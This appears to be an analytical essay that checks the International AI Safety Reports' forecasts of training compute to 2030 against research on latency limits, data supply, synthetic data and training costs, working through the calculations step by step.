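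DeepSeek's researchers found that the best batch size grew faster, roughly with the cube root of compute. With 10,000 times more compute, batches would be about 20 times larger, and training would need only about five times as many updates. In the simulator, this faster growth raises the limit of efficient scaling from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far beyond any forecast for 2030. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that result rather optimistic, because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

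### The latency wall

Training updates have to happen in sequence, as do the forward and backward passes through the layers within each update. Extra chips can shorten each step only until it reaches a minimum delay, which limits how much training can be done in a given time. Larger batches also ease this limit, called the latency wall, because they mean fewer updates.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two matrix multiplications in each of L layers, in both directions, or 4L steps per update. They put the minimum for one step at about 9 microseconds, half for starting a multiplication on a chip and half for communication. With D tokens of training data and b tokens per batch, the run needs D/b updates, so

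run time ≥ 4 × L × (9 microseconds) × D/b.

With 100 layers, one update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Under the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it can have 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, so the largest possible run is

6 × (4.4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

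This limit is about a million times GPT-4's compute, and adding chips cannot raise it. It grows with the square of the batch size and of the run time, and falls with the square of the delay and the number of layers, so the researchers trust the estimate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. They think better connections could shorten the delay by at most a factor of ten, which would raise the limit a hundredfold.

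The assumed batch of 4 million tokens may be too small. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4's batches are rumoured to have reached 60 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3's largest batches were about the same size. If batches that large remain efficient, they raise the wall by a factor of 225. The Epoch 2030 study assumed batches of 60 million tokens and runs of up to nine months. But it also assumed much slower communication and deeper models, and its range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP is close to the simpler estimate.

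The Epoch study did not include the efficiency lost while waiting for data inside each chip. Epoch AI acknowledged in a note that, on current hardware, this would probably matter sooner than latency. This data movement problem could therefore arise much earlier than the latency limit, which looks distant in the study's chart of four constraints.

### What the reports made of these limits

The 2025 Report gives a range of 10,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's compute for the training runs that these limits would make impossible. This range does not match the main thresholds in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, which are 1,000 and one million times GPT-4's compute.

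The Report may have rounded GPT-4's compute to 10²⁵ FLOP. In the paper's simulations, efficiency breaks down between 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ FLOP, and the Epoch study puts the top of the latency range at 10³². Dividing 10²⁹ and 10³² by 10²⁵ gives exactly 10,000 and 10 million. With the same rounding, Epoch's central estimate for chips, 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would be 90,000 times GPT-4's compute, close to the reports' 100,000. The Report does not explain its conversion, so this is only a guess.

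The range runs from the point where training becomes less efficient to the point where it becomes impossible. The 2025 Report called the whole range impossible, which made its own forecast of 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030 look more doubtful than the research suggests. A run of that size would probably use chips inefficiently unless developers trained for longer, used larger batches or improved their networks.

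The 2026 Report removed the constraint, although its higher growth rate means that training runs would reach the limits sooner. If the largest run grew 5x a year from Grok 4, it would pass the lower limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the autumn of 2027 and the upper limit of 2 × 10³¹ in early 2032. At 4x a year, it would reach the lower limit in early 2028. The 2026 Report's 3,000-fold increase would bring the largest run to about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 75 times the lower limit. Reaching that size efficiently would require much larger batches or a combination of longer runs and better networks, and the 2026 Report considers none of these.

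## Whether there is enough training data

Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows with the square root of compute, so a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute needs about 100 times as much data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of C FLOP needs

D = √(20C/6) tokens.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Data needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion |
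| 2026 Report, 125x by 2030 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 450 trillion |
| 2025 Report, 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion |
| 2026 Report, 3,000x by 2030 | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 2,200 trillion |

The table counts all compute as pre-training compute, so it overstates how much data is needed for models such as Grok 4, which were also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. For comparison, the largest training sets that developers had disclosed by mid-2024 contained about 15 trillion tokens.

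Both full editions state that training datasets grow 2.5x a year. This is faster than the rule requires, since compute growth of 4x a year calls for only 2x as much data and growth of 5x for about 2.2x. At 2.5x a year, datasets would become 100 times larger in five years instead of seven. The rate is uncertain. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) fitted a trend to about 80 language models in *Will we run out of data?* and got 2.4x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 3.0x. The 2025 Report gives a second figure in its main text, tenfold growth every three years, which is only about 2.2x a year. Over seven years, datasets would grow 610-fold at the Report's first rate and 215-fold at its second.

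To make models cheaper to run, some developers use far more text than the rule recommends. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about ten times the recommended amount, and the 8-billion-parameter version on nearly a hundred times. The largest models tend to stay closer to the rule because training them for longer is expensive.

### How much public text there is

Both full editions base their view of text supply on Villalobos and colleagues, who revised their paper substantially in 2024. (Ho and Besiroglu are among its co-authors.) The revised version starts from the size of Google's index, which the researchers put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index contains roughly

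(250 × 10⁹) × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

The median estimate, after allowing for uncertainty in each input, is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of the spread comes from the number of web pages, which could be between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets, has about 130 trillion tokens.

As a check, the researchers estimated that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion. That total includes private messages and closed platforms, so it is an upper limit on the amount of text on the public web.

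Much web text is of little use for training. There is no accepted measure of quality, so Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much text other researchers could discard before their models got worse. In one experiment, models did best when trained on only a tenth of the original data. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use 10% to 40% of the web text left after removing duplicates.

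Repetition works in the other direction. A model can go through the same text several times and keep learning, though it learns less with each pass. Muennighoff and colleagues, whose scaling law the paper uses, found that repetition could be worth at most 3 to 15 times as much fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5, because reaching 15 would take a very large number of inefficient passes. Taking the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, the two allowances nearly cancel:

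510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens.

This effective stock would support a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### When a training run could use all of it

The researchers projected demand for training data by extending the past growth of datasets and by applying the square-root rule to a forecast of compute, and gave the two projections equal weight. Demand reaches the effective stock in 2028 in the median case and between 2026 and 2032 in most others. If developers trained on five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, demand would reach the stock about a year earlier, at around 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

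"Running out" of data means that a single training run uses all the suitable text. Developers can reuse that text to train a larger model, but they get less improvement from the extra compute because they can't add more data too.

The first version of the paper, from 2022, projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text, such as books and articles, before 2026 and lower-quality web text between 2030 and 2050. The revised version gives one date range for both. By then, researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than hand-picked collections, and Muennighoff and colleagues had measured the value of repeating training data. The new range is later than the old date for high-quality text but mostly earlier than the old range for lower-quality text.

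Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any developer has already reached this point, because companies no longer publish the size of their largest training sets. Even the 2024 analysis had to leave out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra for this reason.

The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that the 2025 Report forecast for 2030 would need about twice the effective stock of public text. Twice the data corresponds to four times the compute, which is one year of growth on trend. Public text would therefore support that growth until about a year before the run. This shortfall is small given how uncertain the size of the stock is. A training method that let models learn as much from half the text would close the gap, and Villalobos and colleagues think data efficiency may be improving fast enough to do so. The 3,000-fold increase in the 2026 Report would need more than five times the effective stock.

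Private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, which would bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion when added to a high estimate for the public web. But using private messages would seriously violate privacy, and the data belongs to several competing companies. Paying people to write more is even less practical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

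Copyright could also reduce the supply of training data. Epoch AI expects little effect on the total amount, because individual authors would struggle to prove that a company had used their work, and because large publishers can sell licences, as The Atlantic and Vox Media have done. The effect on quality could be larger, since the owners of books and newspapers are among those best able to sue.

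### The reports' verdict and a misplaced number

The 2025 Report projects that there will be enough training data until 2030, but it states in the same passage that demand is growing fast enough to exhaust human-written internet text by then. Both statements can be true only if other kinds of data make up the difference. The 2026 Report keeps the 2030 date and notes that experts disagree about whether a shortage of high-quality data will force developers to change their methods.

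The technical supplement to the 2026 Report puts the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10¹³ tokens and adds that models are already training on datasets close to this limit. If that were right, it would undermine the verdict above, because ten trillion tokens is enough for a run of only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's. But Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and with that limit developers would have run out of text by 2024.

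The supplement cites Villalobos and colleagues for the figure, but in the revised paper, 10 trillion tokens is roughly the size of the largest training sets, and the effective stock is about 40 times larger. The supplement may mix up the two quantities, or it may use a figure from the 2022 version, which counted high-quality text more narrowly. Either way, someone who reads only the supplement would think the supply of text is far smaller than the cited research suggests.

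### Images, video and sensor data

To count images and video alongside text, researchers convert them into tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and assumes that an efficient encoder needs 22 text-equivalent tokens for each image or second:

(10 trillion + 10 trillion) × 22 = 440 trillion tokens.

Public audio would add 50 to 100 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give higher estimates of 300 trillion for images and 1,350 trillion for video.

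The token count depends as much on the number of tokens per image as on the number of images. Chameleon, a model Epoch discusses, uses 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate, the same images and video would come to over 20,000 trillion tokens, although they would contain no more information.

Even the higher estimates would only delay a shortage. Adding 1,650 trillion tokens of images and video to 510 trillion tokens of text would increase the data about 4.2 times and the possible compute about 18 times, which is roughly two years of growth at 4x a year. Villalobos and colleagues therefore conclude that images and video cannot prevent a shortage. Epoch writes that images and video could triple the available data and allow a run about ten times larger. But adding its own estimate of 440 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion tokens of text it counts on the web would not quite double the data, and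 would allow a run only about 3.5 times larger. Epoch may have adjusted for quality and repetition before making the comparison.

A model may also learn little about language from pictures. There are some signs that it can, such as models improving at both speech and text when trained on the two together, but Epoch found too little research to be sure. Developers can also turn video into text by transcribing what people say in it.

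Epoch's range for all kinds of human-made data, 450 trillion to 23,000 trillion effective tokens, is so wide because many uncertain factors multiply. Its illustration of the high end shows how:

1. It starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video.
2. The total doubles by 2030, to 12,000 trillion.
3. Developers discard 80%, which leaves 2,400 trillion.
4. The model goes through the rest ten times, for 24,000 trillion.

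The last step treats ten passes over the data as equal to ten times as much new data, which is twice the maximum that Villalobos and colleagues allowed. With their maximum of five, the high-end total would be 12,000 trillion tokens, enough for 4 × 10³¹ FLOP instead of 2 × 10³². That is still about 200 times more than the run Epoch judged feasible by 2030, so at the high end there is enough data either way. At the low end there is only enough data for 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than a third of that run. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a four in five chance of enough data for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a three in five chance of enough for 1.5 × 10³⁰.

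The 2025 Report converted this range into training runs "a thousand to ten million times larger than GPT-4's". The upper figure matches Epoch's, but the lower one should be about 3,000. The Report adds that these runs require roughly ten times the data, which does not follow from the square-root rule. Under that rule, ten times the data supports 100 times the compute. Using 1,000 times the compute needs about 32 times the data, and using ten million times the compute needs about 3,200 times the data.

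The 2026 Report replaced the range of training runs with token counts.

| Source of data | 2026 Report (tokens) | Villalobos and colleagues (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10¹³ (high quality) | 4 × 10¹⁴ (effective stock) |
| Images | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Video | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 1.35 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sensors | 10¹⁷ a year | No estimate |

In at least one text version of the 2026 Report, the image range starts at 10⁴ tokens. The exponent is almost certainly missing a digit, since 10⁴ tokens is about 7,500 words. If the lower end is 10¹⁴, the ranges for images and video both include the estimates by Villalobos and colleagues.

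But the supplement does not cite them for these ranges. Its source for images, video and sensors is the paper on LAION-5B, a dataset of about six billion captioned images. Even at 1,024 tokens per image, LAION-5B would contain about 6 × 10¹² tokens, and a collection of still images provides no evidence about video or sensors. The sensor figure is the least useful of the four. Under the square-root rule, 10¹⁷ tokens would support a run of 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far beyond any forecast for 2030, but thermostat readings would teach a language model very little. The Report says more generally that the difficulty is the quality and relevance of data, not its quantity.

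### Synthetic data

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is plentiful. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. It is unclear whether a model can learn anything new from such data.

It can when a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a difficult mathematics problem in only 5% of attempts. If it tries 100 times, the chance of at least one correct solution is

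1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

A program that checks a model's answers can keep the correct ones and discard the rest, so the next model trains on work much better than the first model's average. Programmers can do the same with code by running tests. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone.

The method depends heavily on how reliable the check is. If the checker accepts every correct solution but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the model is right with probability p, then

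share of accepted solutions that are correct = p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If 5% of a model's attempts are correct, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad solutions produces a dataset that is 84% correct. If it wrongly accepts 10%, only 34% of the dataset is correct. Extra attempts produce more data but don't improve these percentages. This is why synthetic data has worked best in mathematics and programming, and why progress is harder in fields like medical research, where checking one answer can take months of experiments. Epoch notes that judging is often easier than producing in other fields too, since reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one. Developers could therefore train models as checkers, but the 2026 Report describes this approach as largely theoretical.

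Synthetic data also costs compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer uses an existing model to write the training data for a new one with ten times the compute. The old model reasons step by step, which makes each token of finished text ten times more expensive but improves the quality about as much as ten times more training compute would. If the old model has N parameters, the new one has √10 ≈ 3.2 times as many, and the costs for D tokens are

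writing the data: 2 × N × D × 10 = 20ND

training the new model: 6 × 3.2N × D ≈ 19ND.

Generating the synthetic data takes about as much compute as the training itself, so the total doubles. Training compute doubles about every six months on the current trend, so the increase is feasible if the method works. Epoch called this calculation very speculative in 2024 because nobody had shown that the method worked for pre-training a frontier model.

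### Model collapse

Training on unchecked synthetic text can make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues, whom Villalobos and colleagues cite, trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. The output became more uniform and less realistic with each successive model, an effect they called model collapse.

A simplified example shows one cause. Take a word that makes up one in a million words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model writes a million words, the chance that the word never appears is

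(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

A second model trained only on that text could not learn the word or pass it on to a third. Rare words, facts and styles disappear one after another and do not return. Larger samples slow the loss but do not prevent it, because some are always rare enough to be left out.

Keeping some human text in the training data limits this deterioration, because each new model can learn what the previous one lost. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original human data in each generation, the models deteriorated much less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors kept growing when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed within a limit when it was added to the human data. Filtering also helps, because it removes errors before the next model can learn them. The 2025 Report also describes training a model on wrong answers marked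 as wrong, so that it learns what to avoid.

The replies are convincing about the risk of collapse. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so the most alarming experiments test something that companies are unlikely to do on purpose. But synthetic text may still be less useful than new human text. Some of the studies that Villalobos and colleagues cite found that models improve more slowly with scale when they train on synthetic text. Developers would also need a lot of additional data. With 400 trillion effective tokens of human text, about half the data for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have to come from other sources. For the 2026 Report's 3,000-fold increase, the share would be over 80%.

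### Reinforcement learning and the need for text

Reinforcement learning provides the strongest evidence from 2025 and 2026 that developers can use more compute without more human text. According to the 2026 Report, developers trained the recent reasoning models on millions of chains of reasoning that the models had generated themselves. This training needs problems with checkable answers. A model can attempt each one many times, so training on a fairly small set of problems can use a lot of compute.

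The square-root rule applies only to pre-training, so a run of a given size needs less text if more of its compute goes to reinforcement learning. If half of a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, the run would need 580 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion. If three quarters did, it would need about 410 trillion, almost exactly the effective stock of public text. Reinforcement learning's share was 1% in 2024 and has grown quickly enough to make such proportions imaginable by 2030. But for a run of 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the share would have to be about 97% for the public stock to be enough.

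These figures show only that a developer could spend the compute. No established scaling law describes how much reinforcement learning can replace missing text. Good problems could also run short, since people still have to design many of them and build the programs that check the answers. The 2026 Report notes that most evidence for reasoning methods comes from mathematics and programming. A model trained mostly by reinforcement learning might therefore improve much less at tasks such as writing or planning, where results are hard to check.

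## Whether the money will be spent

Even if the electricity, chips and data for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP are available by 2030, no company will spend about $200 billion on the chips unless it expects to earn the money back. All the editions state that growth in compute depends on investment, but none calculates how much its forecast would require.

### How the editions treated capital

The Interim Report said that large technology companies appeared to have the cash for runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. It added that more money could come from investors, who would become more confident if larger runs produced much better models and might then pay for another round.

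The 2025 Report gave no figure for what companies could afford, but it explained why capital matters so much. The amount of compute a dollar buys had grown 1.35x a year, while training compute had grown 4x, so spending must have grown by about

4 / 1.35 ≈ 3.0x a year.

The 2026 Report was the first to estimate the cost of individual training runs. It put the largest current runs at about $500 million in computing resources and the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If compute grows 5x a year and hardware keeps getting 1.35x cheaper annually, the cost of the largest run rises 3.7x a year. It would then pass $1 billion after about six months and $10 billion after a little over two years. The 2026 Report does not extend the calculation to 2030.

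### What counts as the cost of a training run

The most detailed public estimates come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. A developer still owns its chips after a training run, so the researchers counted only the value that the chips lose during the run. This is called the amortised cost:

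amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours. Chips lose value at a yearly rate of 0.32 as better ones appear, so a chip bought for $10,000 is worth about $7,200 a year later. The researchers then added the cost of electricity.

By this measure, the cost of training the largest models grew 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Using cloud rental prices instead gave almost the same growth rate, 2.5x, but costs about twice as high. When the researchers left out models trained on Google's own chips, which Google does not sell and whose cost they had to estimate, growth was about 3x a year.

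A single model can have very different price tags depending on what is included, as Cottier and colleagues show for GPT-4.

| What is counted for GPT-4 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Final training run, amortised hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Hardware for the final run and all experiments, amortised | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware for the final run | $800 million |

Staff are another large expense. Salaries and shares for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models that the researchers examined most closely, while electricity made up only 2% to 6%. The estimates leave out data centre buildings, training data and interest on loans.

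They may also understate the cost of experiments. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute. That spending also covers general research and models that OpenAI never released, so the two estimates are not quite comparable.

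The Interim Report's claim about cash reserves looks more plausible for amortised cost than for purchase price. At the same hardware prices, a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-4's would have had an amortised cost of $40 billion, which a large technology company could perhaps afford, but buying the hardware would have cost $800 billion.

If costs kept growing 2.4x a year, the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Public estimates have not reached that level. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which plots Epoch's data to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive known run at about $400 million in 2023 dollars, up roughly tenfold since GPT-4. However, estimates for the leading models of 2026 are mostly missing.

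### The price of a run in 2030

The future cost of a run follows from today's cost, the growth in compute and the fall in hardware prices:

future cost = current cost × growth in compute / growth in compute per dollar

Starting from $500 million and allowing five years of hardware improvement at 1.35x a year, the 2026 Report's 3,000-fold increase would cost

$500 million × 3,000 / 1.35⁵ ≈ $335 billion,

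and its 125-fold increase about $14 billion. This assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate and that developers use them as efficiently as today. Switching to less precise numbers could halve the result. If hardware improved by only 1.2x a year, the larger run would cost about $600 billion.

These are amortised costs. The 2026 Report does not define its $500 million figure, but one of its sources is Epoch's analysis of Grok 4, which took about 246 million H100-hours to train. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov (2025), puts the full price of a training system at about $45,000 per H100, including servers, networking and buildings. Under the amortisation formula, a new system at that price costs about $1.65 per chip-hour before electricity, which comes to about $410 million for Grok 4. The Report's figure is therefore much closer to the value the chips lost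 during training than to their purchase price.

A company that buys its training system pays about four times the amortised cost up front, because the hardware loses about 24% of its value (0.32 × 0.75) during a nine-month run.

| Increase in compute over five years | Amortised cost | Price of the hardware, nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 125x | $14 billion | $58 billion |
| 400x (2 × 10²⁹ FLOP) | $45 billion | $185 billion |
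| 3,000x | $335 billion | $1.4 trillion |

The middle row is close to Epoch's estimate of $200 billion, which is some reassurance about the method. In the last row, the hardware for one training run would cost between 4% and 5% of US GDP.

Past spending trends point to the middle row. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 2.4x a year from $500 million, it would reach about $40 billion after five years. With hardware 4.5 times cheaper, that would buy about 360 times as much compute, or 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Developers who kept raising their budgets at the past rate would therefore pay for roughly the run that Epoch judged likely feasible. The 3,000-fold increase would need a budget more than eight times as large.

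### Diminishing returns

The main economic concern in the 2026 Report is that keeping capabilities improving at the same rate will require ever-larger investments. If each noticeable improvement takes ten times the compute of the last, in line with the scaling laws, then at constant hardware prices a $500 million run would be followed by runs of $5 billion, $50 billion and $500 billion. A company can continue only if each improvement brings in several times more revenue than the one before.

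The 2026 Report gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen. Consumers on average do not trust AI systems much, and many businesses are struggling to adopt them. If the investments don't generate enough revenue, companies may sharply reduce their spending, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms. The Report's example of a poor return, the discontinued GPT-4.5, shows that a large training run can be a bad investment at a particular time, but not that larger runs in general are no longer worth the money.

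Fast revenue growth is the usual reply to doubts about spending. It is a good reason to expect spending to keep rising at its past rate, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep up with compute growth of 5x a year. Epoch's *AI in 2030* reported that AI companies' revenue had been tripling each year. If compute grows 5x a year, the cost of the largest training run grows 3.7x a year, so even if revenue kept tripling, that cost would nearly triple relative to revenue over five years. If the cost instead grew at its past rate of 2.4x a year, it would fall to about a third of its current share of revenue.

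If a model has to earn back its amortised training cost within a year, and keeps half its revenue after the cost of serving users, a $45 billion run would need roughly $90 billion in revenue and a $335 billion run roughly $670 billion, not counting experiments or staff. In the discussion below his post, Nesov suggests that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world can earn about $100 billion a year, judging by today's technology giants. That would roughly cover the smaller run. To pay for the larger one, AI would probably have to do much of the work that people are now paid for, a market he puts at tens of trillions of dollars a year.

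Another reply is that developers keep finding new uses for compute. Chips that have finished a training run can serve customers, which makes them a less risky purchase. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its research, includes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But strong demand also makes training more expensive, because chips used for training could be earning money from customers instead. High demand is strong evidence that companies will build more data centres, but weaker evidence that they will use them for much larger training runs.

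Reinforcement learning is the other new use, and Nesov was unsure in 2025 how far it could improve models. He cited an experiment that compared models before and after this training and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. If so, the underlying model would limit the returns from spending more on this training.

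The experiment covered fairly short training runs of 150 to 450 steps, and xAI and others have since used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* showed that the best score on its index of model capabilities had risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models. This trend does not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, but there was no sign by then that the new methods had stopped producing gains.

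### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Spending can't keep multiplying forever, and Nesov tried to estimate when it would have to stop. He compared the systems that developers used, or planned to use, for their largest training runs. The first price in the table comes from Cottier and colleagues and fits his trend well.

| Year | Training system | Speed (16-bit FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
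| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7 × 10¹⁸ | $0.8 billion |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips (Abilene) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | On trend | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | On trend | Not given | $770 billion |

The speed of these systems grows 3.55x a year. About 2.35x of this comes from higher spending and the rest from cheaper computation. Nesov considers it borderline plausible that one company will spend $140 billion in 2028, but thinks $770 billion in 2030 probably can't happen unless AI has become far more valuable by then. Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4x a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but at that slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

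Nesov estimates that the $140 billion system could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest run grew 1.4x a year from 2028, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around 2032 and the 2026 Report's 3,000-fold increase around 2038. But Nesov assumes that training takes three and a half months and uses 16-bit numbers. If the company trained on the same system for nine months, it could reach 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and using 8-bit numbers could double that. A run of the size Epoch described would therefore be possible by 2030 even if spending levelled off at $140 billion in 2028, but the 3,000-fold increase would not be.

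Commenters on the post thought growth after 2028 would be somewhat faster than 1.4x. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit is a large part of the price of a data centre, and that data centres with its chips could become 30% to 60% cheaper if Nvidia lost most of this margin. Nesov replied that this can happen only once and would save less than three of the 22 years. If the margin disappeared before 2030, growth would be faster before the slowdown, but the later rate would stay the same.

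Another commenter estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of from budgets. Factories might produce 1.3x as much chip area each year, with 1.2x as much computation per unit of area, so total computation would grow about 1.56x a year. Nesov got nearly the same number by assuming budgets would keep rising by about 10% a year. He based this on the dot-com boom, when the largest projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. On this estimate, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050.

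The comments also gave a reason to expect slower growth. If chip companies' earnings stop growing, they may stop raising their research budgets, and hardware would then improve more slowly too. The whole argument also depends on whether AI becomes a major commercial success. Nesov did not particularly expect it to fall short of that, but could not rule it out.

### Waiting for returns

Spending could slow before any company reaches the limit of what it can afford. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) starts from investors' uncertainty about returns. An investor unsure whether a thousandfold increase will pay off would rather fund a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide about the next one. The pace of compute growth then depends on how long each step takes, and larger steps take longer.

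| Investment in compute | What the laboratory has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power station | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

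The wait grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this until about 2035. Adding a year for each tenfold increase would explain less than two years of that delay, because a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion. The rest presumably arises because each wait also holds up all the later increases.

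Investors might not have to wait so long. They could use better benchmarks to judge what a model will earn before anyone deploys it, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects normally take one to two years. The article acknowledges that the effect could be half its estimate. The effect also applies to a laboratory's total compute, so the largest training run could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if the laboratory moved chips from other work.

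### What slower spending would do to progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI capabilities. It measured capability by time horizon, which is the time humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a given success rate. The research organisation METR had found that the horizon for 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

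In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β determines how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ determines how much extra experiments help. Eventually, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Since compute and time horizons had both grown exponentially at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues concluded that the two growth rates are proportional. If the exponential growth rate of compute halved, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

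One forecast bases future compute growth on OpenAI's own spending projections, which Efrati and Muppidi reported in 2025. The projections imply that OpenAI's compute will keep growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a success rate of 80%, the delay is seven years. Milestones that fall later on the original trend are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace.

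The evidence behind these dates varies in quality. The figures for OpenAI's early spending come from the tax forms it filed as a non-profit, those for its later spending from Epoch's estimates, and those for the years to 2030 from a press report of internal plans, which the company can change. Still, OpenAI was planning for a slowdown after 2028, even though it has an incentive to show investors fast growth.

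To test their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI systems of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both families, as the model predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest systems. The researchers do not consider the result decisive.

The most important assumption is that research depends on compute alone. The model therefore excludes the possibility that AI systems could do much of the research themselves with few extra chips, which could let algorithms keep improving quickly while compute growth slowed. The dates also depend on the seven-month doubling time, and would be earlier if time horizons had begun to grow faster.

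### Spending up to late 2026

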